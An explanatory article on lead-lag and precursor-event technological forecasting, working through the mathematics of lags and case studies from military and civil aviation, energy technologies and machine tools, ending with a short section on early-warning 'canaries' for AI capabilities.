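# Lead-lag and precursor-event forecasting of technology

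## What is a lead-lag forecast, and how is one made?

Technological forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and processes will be able to do, when they will arrive and how widely people will use them. Armed forces and companies use such predictions when they commit money years ahead. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern form of the discipline to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 survey for the US Army Air Forces, and to the RAND Corporation, which later developed the Delphi method, a structured way of polling experts.

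Lead-lag forecasting is one of the simpler quantitative methods in the field. The forecaster finds one technology, the leader, that reaches each level of performance before another, the follower. The time between them is the lag. If the lag has been ten years, the leader's performance today becomes the forecast of the follower's performance ten years from now. The accuracy of the forecast depends on how steady the lag is. The usual example is forecasting the performance of airliners from that of military aircraft.

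Joseph P. Martino, a mathematician and US Air Force officer who later wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making* (first edition 1972), set out the lead-lag idea in a 1969 article for *Air University Review*. He called it the precursor method and described it as a useful variant of trend extrapolation that relates two areas of technology "with one leading the other by a predictable interval". His example was the top speeds of American combat and transport aircraft. Martino thought such a forecast was more credible than a plain extrapolation, especially when the two trends are logically connected. He supported this with a chart and a plausible mechanism, but did not count how past forecasts of this kind had turned out.

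Lead-lag forecasting shares assumptions with two older methods. In trend extrapolation, the forecaster plots the performance of successive devices against time and continues the line. In forecasting by analogy, the forecaster picks a past case and assumes that the new one will unfold in the same way. Martino said in The Future Of's radio programme *How Forecasters Forecast* that every rational forecaster must assume either that a historical pattern will repeat or that a current pattern will continue. A lead-lag forecast assumes both that the follower will repeat the leader's path and that the lag will continue as before.

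Lead-lag forecasting draws on both extrapolation and analogy, which probably explains why writers have had trouble classifying it. The second edition of *Forecasting and Management of Technology* sorts forecasting techniques into five families but says that neither analogy nor lead-lag indicators fit clearly into any of them. Martino put the precursor method under extrapolation, yet his examples of analogy include the delay between a technology's introduction in one social setting and in another. In *Business and Competitive Analysis*, Fleisher and Bensoussan (2007) recommend a still looser approach, in which the analyst uses only the shape of the precursor's curve as a guide.

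### A shifted series or a single event

François Hetman describes the method under the heading "Trend Correlation" in *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977), a survey for AGARD, NATO's advisory group for aerospace research. In his account, one technology can serve as a precursor to another when engineers can apply advances in the first to the second. The analyst can then forecast the second technology from the precursor's achievements and the observed time lag. Hetman notes that the method also goes by names that refer to precursive events or indicators.

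Those names cover two different methods. In the first, the forecaster shifts the leader's whole record of speed, efficiency or capacity forward in time to produce a curve. In the second, the forecaster reasons from a precursor event, a single dated occurrence such as the first flight test of a new kind of engine, to a later event such as the engine's entry into airline service. With two series, the forecaster can measure the lag at every level of performance that both have reached, and so follow one relationship over time. Two events give only one interval, so to learn how much that interval varies, the forecaster has to pool cases from different technologies and ask how often the second event never came. Martino returned to precursors of this kind in a 1987 article.

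Hetman's heading also covers the multiple-trend forecast, which relies on arithmetic rather than a lag between a leader and a follower. If a quantity is by definition the product of others, the analyst can forecast those and multiply them. His example is airline passenger miles, which are the product of plane miles, seating capacity and the share of seats filled.

### From a pair of technologies to a forecast

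A forecaster first chooses a leader and a follower, and needs a reason to expect their trends to be linked. Martino warned that some trends appear to correlate even though the technologies have no logical connection. Hetman likewise restricts strict use of the method to pairs with a causal link or a common cause. The forecaster can check for such a link by asking what passes from the leader to the follower and why it takes so long. If the delay comes from the time it takes for a component to become cheap, or for a regulator to approve it, the forecaster knows which change would make the lag stop holding.

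The next step is to choose a measure of performance. *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021), citing Martino among others, defines a measure as a quantity that describes the state of a technology at a given time, and requires it to show a trend. For a lead-lag forecast, the measure must also matter to the users of both technologies, since otherwise the follower's designers have no motive to pursue it. Martino observed that payload multiplied by cruising speed reflects the purpose of a transport aircraft better than top speed, the obvious choice. He also wanted a measure that applies to devices working on different principles, so that the series can continue when one kind of machine replaces another.

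The third step is to find the lag, which Hetman considers the major difficulty. Leader and follower devices rarely reach exactly the same level, so the analyst must interpolate between the values of one or the other, a procedure he calls "not without risk". To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose one leader device scores 100 in year 0, the next scores 200 in year 10, and the follower reaches 150 in year 18. If the leader's level rose in a straight line between its two devices, it reached 150 in year 5, and the lag is 13 years. If it grew by a steady percentage, it reached 150 just before year 6, and the lag is about 12 years. But no leader device had achieved 150 until the one that scored 200 in year 10, and counting from that device gives a lag of only 8 years.

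The lag can also be wrong if the leader and follower are dated at different stages of development. Hetman reproduces a list of seven levels that a forecast may address: scientific understanding, laboratory demonstration, full-scale prototype, first operational use, wide adoption, social consequences and future needs. A forecaster who dates the leader by its prototype and the follower by its commercial introduction overstates the lag by the time it takes to develop a prototype into a commercial product.

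One lag is not enough, so the forecaster measures the lag at several levels and looks at the results in order. For economic series, Gottlieb (1976), in *Long Swings in Urban Development*, prescribes counting the years of lead or lag, taking the mean, and giving the average deviation as a measure of spread. Lags of 8, 10, 11 and 15 years have a mean of 11 and an average deviation of 2. Those two figures would describe the lags fairly if they came in a jumbled order, but if they came in the order listed, the lag is growing and 11 years is a poor estimate of the next one.

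The forecaster then shifts the leader's performance curve later by the lag. If L(t) is the leader's performance at time t, the forecast for the follower is F(t) = L(t − lag). Repeating the shift with the shortest and longest plausible lags gives a range. The faster the leader's performance grows, the more an error in the lag changes the forecast. If the leader's performance doubles every five years, a two-year error in the lag makes the forecast too high or too low by a factor of about 1.3.

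The method cannot project farther ahead than the lag, as Martino states. With a lag of ten years, next year's forecast for the follower comes from what the leader did nine years ago, and the forecast for year ten comes from what the leader is doing now. A forecast for year eleven would need next year's data on the leader. Forecasting beyond the lag therefore requires extrapolating the leader first, which adds the error of that extrapolation to the error in the lag. A long lag allows a long forecast, as Hetman notes, but it also leaves more time for conditions to change before the follower reaches the same point. Where the lag is a matter of months, as it may be for open-weight AI models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), the forecast covers only months.

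### When the lag stays constant

Exponential growth is the natural case to work through, since it is common in technology. *Anticipating the Next Technology* cites earlier work that describes exponential laws for 62 different technologies. Let the leader start at level L0 and grow at rate g, and let the follower start at F0 and grow at rate h. At time t the follower stands at F0·e^(ht). The leader passed that same level at some earlier moment, t − lag, so

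L0·e^(g(t − lag)) = F0·e^(ht).

Taking logarithms and solving for the lag gives

lag = ln(L0/F0)/g + (1 − h/g)t.

The first term is the lag at the start. The second is the drift, which is zero only when g = h. If the leader grows faster, the lag increases without limit. If the follower grows faster, the lag shrinks to zero at t = ln(L0/F0)/(h − g), after which the follower is ahead.

In an invented example, the leader doubles every 5 years and the follower every 6, and the lag starts at 10 years. Ten years is two doublings for the leader, so if the follower begins at 1, the leader begins at 4.

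| Level | Leader reaches it | Forecast for follower, with a fixed 10-year lag | Follower reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | year 0 | year 10 | year 12 |
| 8 | year 5 | year 15 | year 18 |
| 16 | year 10 | year 20 | year 24 |

The forecast is two years early at first, then three, then four. Remeasuring the lag in year 12 reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The new lag of 12 years puts level 16 in year 22, which is still two years too early. The drift is hard to see while it is happening because it adds only one year to the lag for every six that pass, whereas the choice of interpolation method in the earlier example changed the lag by up to five years.

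A forecaster can estimate the drift and correct for it. On perfectly smooth exponential data, however, substituting the drifting lag into L(t − lag) gives F0·e^(ht), which is the follower's own trend line. The forecaster could have drawn that line without the leader's data. The leader adds information only where its record departs from a smooth trend, as in a spurt or plateau, and the follower later repeats the departure.

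The lag is easy to confuse with the gap, which is the difference in performance between leader and follower at one moment. If both technologies double every five years and the lag stays at ten years, the gap also doubles every five years, although the follower is no further behind in time. The gap can also shrink while the lag grows. Suppose the leader has been doubling every five years but stalls at level 4 in year 0, when the follower is at level 1 and doubling every ten years. The gap falls from 3 units in year 0 to 2 in year 10 and zero in year 20, while the lag grows from 10 years to 15 and then 20. Someone watching the gap would think the follower was catching up rapidly, but a forecaster who assumed a ten-year lag would have expected it to reach level 4 in year 10, a decade too early.

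### Why two rising series nearly always correlate

Sliding one series along the other and keeping the shift with the highest correlation is almost always a bad way to find the lag between two technologies. An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and any two rising straight lines correlate perfectly, however far one is shifted. Real data add some noise, but the correlation stays high at a shift of zero, five or twenty years, and the best shift may depend on accidents in a few data points. Martino's 1969 article, for example, charts the efficiency of lamps and the speed of aircraft. Both rose for decades, so this method would find a plausible-looking lag between them.

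One safeguard is to compare changes instead of levels. The forecaster computes the yearly growth of each series and checks whether the leader's fast years precede the follower's by a regular interval. Steady growth then contributes nothing to the correlation, which reflects only the irregularities. Statisticians build the same precaution into their models of leading indicators. *The Transfer Function Model*, for instance, assumes that both the indicator and its target are stationary, meaning that each has a constant mean, variance and covariance.

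Comparing yearly changes loses much of the data. Technologies advance in steps, as new devices appear, so most yearly changes are zero and a few are large. Interpolating between devices fills the gaps with changes that never happened. With a dozen devices in each series, a forecaster could easily miss a real link. If the changes show no pattern, the lag lacks statistical support, but the causal link may still be real.

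The other safeguard is to test the forecast on held-out years. The forecaster estimates the lag using only data up to some past date, forecasts the years after it and compares the result with what happened. The forecast also has to be compared with a baseline, and the natural one is an extrapolation of the follower's own trend. Economists already make such comparisons. *Introduction to Financial Forecasting in Investment Analysis*, for example, compares forecasts of US output based on an index of leading indicators with several naive models. For a technology, the choice of held-out years matters because if both series climbed steadily throughout, the lead-lag forecast and the extrapolation will be nearly the same and the test cannot separate them. The years worth holding out are those that come one lag after the leader stalled or jumped.

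## Did civil aviation follow military aviation at a steady interval?

The standard example is based on a chart in a 1962 report on technological forecasting by Ralph Lenz of the US Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division. The chart plots the top speeds of combat and transport aircraft by year on a logarithmic scale. Both trends rise, with transports below fighters and bombers.

Ten years later the US government reprinted the chart, with newer data on transports, in a study of what civil aviation had gained from military research. The Defense Department, NASA and the Department of Transportation carried out the study, known as RADCAP, and Paulisick (1972) reports its results in *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress*. Paulisick and his colleagues saw in the chart a clear military lead and a lag that had lengthened as combat aircraft became faster. The arrival of jet airliners in the late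 1950s shortened the lag somewhat, but it soon began to grow again.

A few dates give a rough measure of how much civil aviation's lag behind military aviation grew. The first operational American jet fighter, the P-80, appeared in 1944, and the Boeing 707, an airliner of about the same speed, entered service 14 years later, in 1958. The F-100, the first production aircraft to exceed the speed of sound in level flight, dates from 1953, and Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, began carrying passengers 23 years later, in 1976.

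### The supersonic forecast

In 1972 Concorde and its Soviet counterpart, the Tu-144, were flying but not yet in service. Paulisick and his colleagues expected them to shorten the lag as jet engines had done, and wrote that "another step change in this relationship appears at hand". Hetman's copy of the chart, published in 1977, has points labelled Mach 2.2 and Mach 2.7, the speeds planned for Concorde and for the American supersonic transport, the Boeing 2707. Congress had stopped funding the Boeing in 1971.

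The step change in airliner speed did not last. Only British Airways and Air France flew Concorde in regular service, with 14 aircraft between them, and they retired it in 2003. The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. No other supersonic airliner has entered service, and new long-haul airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85, no faster than the Boeing 747 did in 1970.

A forecast based on the chart would have been badly wrong. The SR-71, a US reconnaissance aircraft that flew at more than three times the speed of sound, entered service in 1966. A 14-year lag would have put a Mach 3 airliner in service in 1980, and a 23-year lag in 1989. By 2026, 60 years after the SR-71 entered service, there was still no such airliner in sight. The military trend had also ended, since air forces stopped seeking ever higher speeds and later fighters were slower than the SR-71.

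Paulisick and his colleagues had already identified the main reason. Each increase in speed was harder and more expensive to achieve than the last, and speed mattered less for transport aircraft than for combat aircraft. A bomber crew's survival could depend on outrunning an interceptor, while an airline passenger saved a few hours and the airline had to recover the cost of the extra fuel from the fare. In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. The early part of the chart shows none of this because airlines and air forces both had good reasons to want more speed up to about 600 miles per hour. Their aims diverged only at higher speeds, where forecasters had no data on civil aircraft.

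Forecasters using Martino's preferred measure for transports, payload multiplied by cruising speed, would have had some warning. Concorde carried about 100 passengers at roughly 1,350 miles per hour, or 135,000 seat-miles per hour. An early 747 with 374 seats, flying at 580 miles per hour, produced about 217,000. Airlines sell seat-miles, and the 747 produced 60% more of them per hour despite its lower speed, with far less fuel per passenger.

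### Fifty-one advances

Speed may be an unusually hard test, but RADCAP also contains one that doesn't depend on it. It lists 51 major advances in American aviation since 1925, from retractable landing gear to weather satellites. For each, it records the date of a significant event, such as a successful demonstration, the source of funding, and the years of first military and first civil use. The military sponsored about 70% of the advances, civilian government agencies 18% and private companies 12%. The military share rose from half before 1941 to about 80% after 1950.

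The team called its selection of advances for the list "very difficult and subjective" and relied partly on the recollections of veterans of the field. The Defense Department agreed to the study because the study could highlight the side benefits of military programmes, so the list may favour military successes. Sponsorship is also only indirect evidence of a lead, since an airline can be the first to use something the Navy paid for.

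The table gives Paulisick's average number of years from demonstration to first use. The figures in parentheses show how many of the period's advances each average covers. Those figures and the last column are derived from the individual dates in the study.

| Period | Years to first military use | Years to first private-sector use | Years from military to civil use, same advances |
|---|---|---|---|
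| 1925–1940 | 2.79 (14 of 14) | 3.57 (14 of 14) | 0.8 |
| 1941–1950 | 3.46 (13 of 13) | 8.10 (10 of 13) | 4.5 |
| 1951–1960 | 2.91 (12 of 12) | 5.36 (11 of 12) | 2.3 |
| 1961–1972 | 3.00 (7 of 12) | 3.67 (3 of 12) | 1.3 |

The military average stays close to three years, while the civil average more than doubles and then falls back. Subtracting one column from the other does not give the lag between military and civil use, because the two columns average different sets of advances. The military figure for 1961–1972 includes four advances that no civil operator had adopted. Subtracting the columns for that period gives 0.7 years, about half the lag for the three advances that have both dates.

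Of the 38 advances on the whole list with both a military and a civil date, military use came first in 22, civil use came first in 8, and the two came in the same year in 8. Civil use followed military use by an average of 2.2 years, with an average deviation of 3.5 years. A forecaster who added 2.2 years to the date of first military use would typically have missed the date of first civil use by more than 2.2 years.

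Before the Second World War, the military had hardly any lead over civil aviation. In RADCAP's table for 1925–1940, the military was first with only 5 of the 14 advances. Airlines or private builders were first with retractable landing gear, the autopilot and the streamlined engine cowling. Most of that period's average interval comes from a single case, high-octane fuel, which the Army and Navy adopted as standard in 1936. The airlines stayed with a cheaper grade until after the war because they could do without the extra performance. The same difference in aims later stopped the supersonic airliner.

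Sometimes civil aviation adopted a technology first. Thrust reversers, which direct a jet engine's exhaust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, began as a military project in 1946. They added weight that the armed forces were reluctant to accept, and a civil prototype had them nine years before any operational military aircraft did.

### Three lags from one aeroplane

Paulisick and his colleagues single out three of the slower cases. According to their text, the jet engine took 1 year to reach military use and 3 years to reach commercial use, swept wings took 2 and 9 years, and titanium took 5 and 7. The jet engine's commercial figure is almost certainly a misprint for 13, because the study's table dates the engine to 1941 and its first civil use to 1954. The civil average of 8.10 years for the period is also correct only with a 13-year lag.

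With that correction, the civil lags are 13, 9 and 7 years. All three end with the first flight of the Boeing 707's prototype in 1954, so they differ only because the advances started in different years. The same aircraft also had the first civil thrust reversers. Airlines therefore got all four advances when Boeing built a jet airliner, rather than taking up each one after its own delay. A forecaster in 1950 would have learned more from asking when an American manufacturer would start building a jet airliner than from averaging the delays of earlier inventions.

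The result also depends on the choice of end date. The 707 did not carry airline passengers until 1958, so dating those four advances by airline service would add four years to each and raise the period's civil average from 8.1 to 9.7 years. The British Comet, however, had carried passengers by jet in 1952, so a forecaster who counted all the world's airlines would have found a much shorter lag for the jet engine than one who counted only American aircraft.

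### Why the last average is too low

The average in the civil column falls from 8.10 years to 5.36 and then 3.67, which suggests that airlines became quicker to adopt new technology after 1950, though part of the first drop comes from a change in the kind of advance. Paulisick and his colleagues point out that most of the advances of the 1950s were in support equipment and manufacturing, where a failure was less likely to endanger a flight than a fault in an engine or a wing.

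Much of the second drop comes from censoring, the bias caused by leaving cases out of an average lag because the follower has not yet caught up. The study ended in 1972, so an advance demonstrated in 1965 could enter the average only if civil operators adopted it within seven years, and one from 1970 only if they adopted it within two. Nine of the twelve advances from 1961–1972 had no civil date, including fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical linkages with electrical signals, and strong, light composite materials. The 3.67-year average covers only the other three, with lags of 8 years for microelectronics, 3 for the high-bypass turbofan engine and zero for a method of clearing fog that an airline had developed itself.

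A lower limit on the bias comes from assuming that civil operators adopted all nine missing advances in 1972, the earliest date still possible. The lags would then be 11 years for composites, 8 for navigation satellites, and as little as 2 for the three advances from 1970. These nine lags total 54 years and the three known ones total 11, so the average over all twelve is 5.4 years. This minimum is already as high as the average for the 1950s. The true average must be higher, because several of the nine took many more years to reach airliners and some never did.

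Paulisick and his colleagues noticed the blanks and explained that new advances need time for testing and refinement. They still put the 3.67 years in their summary table beside the earlier periods and gave it equal weight in the overall civil average of 5.17 years. Anyone who took 3.67 years as the current lag in 1972 would have expected airlines to adopt the remaining advances far too soon.

### Engines that followed closely

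The best evidence for the method comes from engines. Paulisick and his colleagues list the first-flight dates of military engines and the commercial versions derived from them. The T-56, which powers the C-130 military transport, flew in December 1956, and its commercial version flew in the Lockheed Electra airliner a year later. The TF-39 flew in the C-5 military transport in June 1968, and its commercial equivalent, the CF-6, flew in the DC-10 airliner in August 1970. Two fighter engines reached airliners after about one and a half and two and a half years.

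These lags are much more regular than those for the 51 advances, as one would expect. The same company made both versions of each engine, so the technology did not have to move between organisations. A military transport also does nearly the same job as an airliner. The Air Force wanted an engine for the C-5 with more than 40,000 pounds of thrust and better fuel consumption, and the makers of wide-body airliners needed the same. Military money also helped fund the development of civil engines. The Air Force spent at least $30 million on a competing Pratt & Whitney design for the C-5's engine, and that design became the basis of the 747's engine.

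There are exceptions even among engines. The J-57, which powered the B-52 bomber, took almost six years to reach the 707. The turbofan that Pratt & Whitney built from parts of its military engines flew in an airliner in June 1960, nine months before it flew in a bomber.

The more serious limitation is that a two-year lag is too short to be much use, because airlines have usually ordered the civil aircraft before the military engine flies. Pan Am ordered the 747 in 1966 and American Airlines ordered the DC-10 in February 1968, both before the C-5 first flew. For these aircraft, airline orders gave an earlier and more reliable forecast than the military precursor did.

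### When the leader stops leading

Close transfer of this kind also depended on the military continuing to develop large aircraft. The 707 owed much to Boeing's experience with two jet bombers, the B-47 and B-52. In six case studies of airliners, Paulisick and his colleagues found that the direct transfer of hardware, tooling and production methods had declined because the military had started fewer large aircraft since the mid-1950s. In 1972 the armed forces were not actively considering any new long-range transport. Civil aviation was still benefiting from military research much as before, so a forecaster who counted only useful military research programmes would have missed the decline in direct transfer.

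*Bomber R&D Since 1945*, a later RAND history by Lorell, Saunders and Levaux (1995), divides the jet age into three periods. No new American bomber completed development in the second, from about 1960 to the mid-1970s, so a lead-lag forecaster would have had no new data point for the leader for about fifteen years. When bomber development revived, its central aim was stealth, the ability to avoid detection by radar, which airlines have no use for.

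Lorell and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether experience with one kind of aircraft helps a company build another. They found a strong link between fighters and bombers, but a much weaker one than they had expected between airliners and bombers. This is indirect evidence on the lag, because it concerns what bomber designers can learn from airliners, while the forecaster cares about what airliner designers can learn from bombers. Still, it fits the view that bombers and airliners had become different engineering problems. Government laboratories also remained a far more common source of breakthroughs in bombers than the commercial sector. The military therefore kept its lead in bomber technology, but airlines had less and less reason to follow it.

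In electronics, the lead passed from military to civilian users. According to Paulisick, the American industry that makes integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one chip, grew out of two military contracts that demonstrated production processes in 1961. The circuits were in a military navigation system by 1963 and reached the Boeing 747 in 1969, a lag of six years. The US government bought practically all the integrated circuits that American firms made in 1962, but by 1968 other customers were buying more than half.

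Sales figures date the reversal only loosely, because the main customer did not necessarily have the best technology. A firmer marker is June 1994, when Defense Secretary William Perry ordered the armed services to use commercial specifications instead of military ones wherever they could. By then the Pentagon was worried about missing what civilian industry had to offer. The defence and intelligence sponsors of the National Research Council's 2010 study of forecasting had the same concern. They asked for particular attention to fields where market demand drives innovation, recognising that an enemy's most disruptive technology might come from a civilian product.

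Satellite navigation falls between these cases. The Defense Department developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own needs, but had almost no lead over civilians in using it. The National Research Council notes that civilians adopted GPS before the system was fully operational.

The lag formula allows for a reversal like the one in electronics, but forecasters can't use it to tell in advance that the growth rates are about to change. In 1970 a forecaster could reasonably have used military electronics to predict what airliners would carry six years later. By the 1990s forecasters would have done better to use commercial electronics to predict military electronics.

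## How reliably do precursor events foretell later use?

To forecast from precursor events, a forecaster lists the steps a technology must pass before a given use, dates those it has already passed, and estimates the remaining wait from technologies that passed the same steps earlier. Martino took up this approach in his 1987 article *Using precursors as leading indicators of technological change*. The approach assumes that innovation follows some order. According to *Technology indicators in corporate forecasting* (1989), innovation takes place in stages, though not in the straight line that simple models suggest, and forecasters who recognise the first stages may be able to forecast the later ones.

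Inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position from its own accelerations without any outside signal, followed a typical path to airline use. Paulisick and his colleagues record that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a system for the Air Force in 1953 and that military aircraft first used one operationally in 1963. That same year, Pan American tested a military system in a DC-8 airliner. A forecaster could then have predicted airline use in 1967 or 1968, because the advances of the 1940s had reached civil use an average of 4.5 years after military use. RADCAP dates airline use to 1967. Much of the forecast's accuracy would have been luck, because the individual lags behind that average ranged from 16 years to minus 9, the latter for thrust reversers, which reached civil use nine years before military use.

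The 1967 date almost certainly refers to Sperry's equipment for the Boeing 707. Airlines withdrew that equipment in 1968 because it did not meet the Federal Aviation Administration's accuracy standard. Lasting use began with other makers' systems on the Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970. A forecaster therefore has to decide in advance whether a trial, a first sale or continuing use counts as the later event.

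### False alarms, long waits and missed warnings

A precursor forecast can fail in three ways: the later event never follows (a false alarm), it follows after a much longer or shorter wait than in earlier cases, or it happens without the expected precursor (a missed warning). The average wait does not measure how common false alarms and missed warnings are.

Suppose that later use eventually follows a share p of all precursors, and that F(t) is the fraction of those successes that arrive within t years. The chance of later use within t years of a precursor is then p × F(t). If w years have gone by and nothing has happened, the chance that later use will still come is

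p(1 − F(w)) / (1 − p·F(w)).

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of precursors lead to later use, half of those within 15 years and 90% within 30. The chance that a precursor will lead to use is then 60% at the start, 43% after 15 years without use, and 13% after 30. A forecaster who keeps adding the average wait to the precursor's date misses this decline.

Until the later event happens, nobody can be sure whether a precursor was a false alarm or just early. The American company Packard built a turbofan engine between 1943 and 1946, but the project ended because there was no suitable aircraft for it. By 1950 the engine would have looked like a false alarm, yet a turbofan was flying on an airliner in 1960.

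False alarms and missed warnings must also be counted from different samples. A researcher counts false alarms by starting with precursors and following them forward, and missed warnings by starting with later events and looking back for what preceded them. RADCAP's list allows a rough count of missed warnings if first military use is the precursor and first civil use the later event. Of the 38 advances with both dates, 16 had civil use first or in the same year, so a forecaster watching the military would have had no useful notice of them. For example, Telstar relayed television in 1962, but the armed forces began using communications satellites in 1966.

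These are ordinary advances in one industry. The National Research Council is more pessimistic about the most disruptive technologies, and considers current forecasting methods generally incapable of predicting extreme scenarios. It advises forecasters to look at developments that seem improbable, since people usually ignore them.

### What became of the advances of the 1960s

RADCAP's list for 1961–1972 is a good test of false alarms because nine of its advances still had no civil use when the team compiled it, so the team could not have chosen them for their later success in airliners. The table follows six of the nine to 2026. Its last column gives the result under a stricter definition of the later event, where that changes the result.

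| Advance | RADCAP's date | First airliner use | Wait in years | Wait on a stricter definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced composites | 1961 | 1973, trial wing panels on the Boeing 737 | 12 | 21 (standard parts on the Boeing 767, 1982) |
| Satellite navigation | 1964 | about 1993, GPS | 29 | 29 |
| Vertical and short take-off aircraft | 1964 | none | over 60 | over 60 |
| Fly-by-wire control | 1970 | 1976, analogue system on Concorde | 6 | 18 (digital system on the Airbus A320, 1988) |
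| Supercritical wing, shaped to delay the rise in drag near the speed of sound | 1970 | 1974, Airbus A300 | 4 | 12 (first American airliner, the Boeing 767, 1982) |
| Advanced blown flaps, which use engine air to increase lift | 1970 | none in regular passenger service on any scale | over 50 | over 50 |

Four of the six reached airliners, taking an average of 13 years by the looser definition and 20 by the stricter one. Both figures are far above RADCAP's censored average of 3.67 years.

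Four successes in six cases is weak evidence about precursors in general. An exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 22% to 96%. The count also depends on which advances are included. The variable-sweep wing, also on RADCAP's list, has never flown on an airliner, and adding it makes the count four out of seven. Experts chose the list as the most significant advances of their day, so ordinary demonstrations probably succeed less often.

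Paulisick and his colleagues were most confident about composites, which they thought very likely to appear in commercial airliners "by the middle or end of the decade". They were right if trial parts count, since NASA and Boeing began putting graphite-fibre panels on airliners in 1973, but about three years too early if only standard production parts count. Composites did not make up half of an airliner's structural weight until the Boeing 787 entered service in 2011, fifty years after the precursor.

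Fly-by-wire and satellite navigation also reached airliners, but not by the routes the precursors suggested. Concorde's prototype flew with electrically signalled controls in 1969, a year before RADCAP's date for the American advance, so that advance could not have been used to forecast Concorde's controls. RADCAP dates satellite navigation from an experiment that led to the Navy's Transit system. Transit gave a position only from time to time, which suited ships and submarines far better than airliners, and airlines had to wait for GPS, a different system.

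Both failures were meant for a kind of air travel that never developed. In 1972, planners hoped to relieve congestion with a short-haul network separate from the long-haul airports, and saw short take-off aircraft as a candidate for it. RADCAP rated the match between military work on such aircraft and civil needs as high. But cities did not build the network, and airlines kept flying ordinary jets from ordinary runways. The C-17 military transport did adopt blown flaps, because the armed forces needed to land heavy loads on short strips. The closest civil case is probably the Soviet An-74, a small transport that directs engine exhaust over its flaps and flew mostly freight.

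A Navy fighter flew in 1953 with a simpler version of the 1970 blown flaps, and engineers tested blown flaps on a Boeing 707, but no airline had adopted them by 1972. A forecaster who treated the 1970 version as a new precursor would have ignored nearly two decades of evidence that airlines did not want the technology enough to pay for it.

### Energy technologies

Aviation may be a slow industry because new equipment has to meet strict safety rules. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) covers 16 technologies, from steam engines to mobile phones. The formative phase is the early period in which makers experiment with designs and a market begins to form. Bento and Wilson measure it from when makers first sell a technology in a continuing series to when 2.5% of its potential users have adopted it.

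The phase lasted 22 years on average, with a median of 20. It ranged from 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, an oil-refining process, to 85 for the stationary steam engine. Without the steam engine, the average falls to 18 years. The phase lasted between 13 and 25 years for 11 of the 16 technologies, which is regular enough to give a forecaster a rough starting point.

The choice of precursor matters much more than this range suggests. On the main definition, wind power took 15 years, from 1977, when Danish makers began serial production, to 1992, when the technology reached the 2.5% threshold. But a windmill was generating electricity in 1887. Measured from the earliest plausible start to the latest plausible end, wind power took 115 years, and the average for all 16 technologies is 75. Serial production is therefore a far better precursor than a first working device, though it gives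 less notice. Even serial production comes late in a technology's history. Bento and Wilson cite earlier research on 30 American product innovations, which took an average of 30 years from invention to commercial sale and another 14 until sales took off.

Bento and Wilson looked for what made the phase shorter. It averaged 17 years for technologies that could readily replace an existing one using infrastructure already in place, and 31 years for those that needed new infrastructure or new habits. The difference depends heavily on the steam engine, one of only six technologies in the slower group. Without it, that group's average would be about 20 years. Bento and Wilson call the result only indicative.

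War probably had a stronger effect. Catalytic cracking took 4 years, jet aircraft 7 and nuclear power 13. Bento and Wilson link all three to the Second World War, when military users cared little about price and firms shared intellectual property. Unit size and initial cost did not explain the differences, and newer technologies showed no clear tendency to get through the phase faster.

All 16 technologies succeeded, so the study cannot show how often a technology enters serial production and then fails. It therefore provides evidence on F in the formula above but none on p. Bento and Wilson recommend studying such failures. They also warn against using their method for prospective analysis, because some of its measures depend on knowing how large the market eventually became.

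### Machine tools and the order of the signals

A forecaster can watch several indicators, rather than a single event, and ask which moves first. Ehrnberg and Jacobsson (1997) did this in *Indicators of discontinuous technological change* for two shifts in machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. In the first, computer-controlled machines replaced conventional ones. In the second, manufacturers adopted flexible manufacturing systems, which link computer-controlled machines to make a variety of parts.

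For computer-controlled machines, relative prices changed and new firms entered first. Patents and publications increased only when the machines were already spreading widely, too late to give early warning. For flexible manufacturing systems, new firms and publications both preceded wide adoption by some years. The entry of new firms was thus the only indicator that gave early warning in both cases, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. Ehrnberg and Jacobsson conclude that researchers still need to learn under what conditions each indicator works.

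A related scheme assumes a fixed order, in which scientific papers come first, then engineering papers, patents and news stories. Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, tested it by counting yearly mentions of three technologies in different databases. They found that the order can hold when a technology grows out of science but does not seem to work as a general model. Patent counts can also mislead, because companies sometimes take out patents to block competitors, and a change in patent policy can set off a surge of applications without any change in the technology.

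### Canaries for AI

In AI, the nearest equivalent of a precursor event is a "canary". Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, took the term from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Experts list milestones in AI progress, then together map how the milestones depend on one another. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), the first version of the proposal, uses the name only for milestones that underpin several others. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with early warnings of harm from language models and of progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

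Asking experts which advances depend on which is better than listing impressive achievements, but the experts may be wrong about the dependencies. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (June 2020) summarises an earlier list of canaries, or early warning signs, for artificial general intelligence, which included fully autonomous driving and conversation systems able to answer complex queries. Chatbots have since become very good at answering such queries, while driverless taxis still operate only in selected areas. Anyone who thought AI had to achieve fully autonomous driving before it could become widely useful would have missed the rise of language models.

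Later proposals have tied the idea more closely to safety rules. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) calls for standard lists of "precursory capabilities", skills a model needs to carry out a particular dangerous action. If a skill really is indispensable, the dangerous capability cannot arrive without it, so in principle there would be no missed warnings. False alarms would still be possible, and the precursor would not indicate how soon the dangerous capability will follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably, and gives the example of models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. A similar change could give a model the precursor skill and the dangerous one on the same day.

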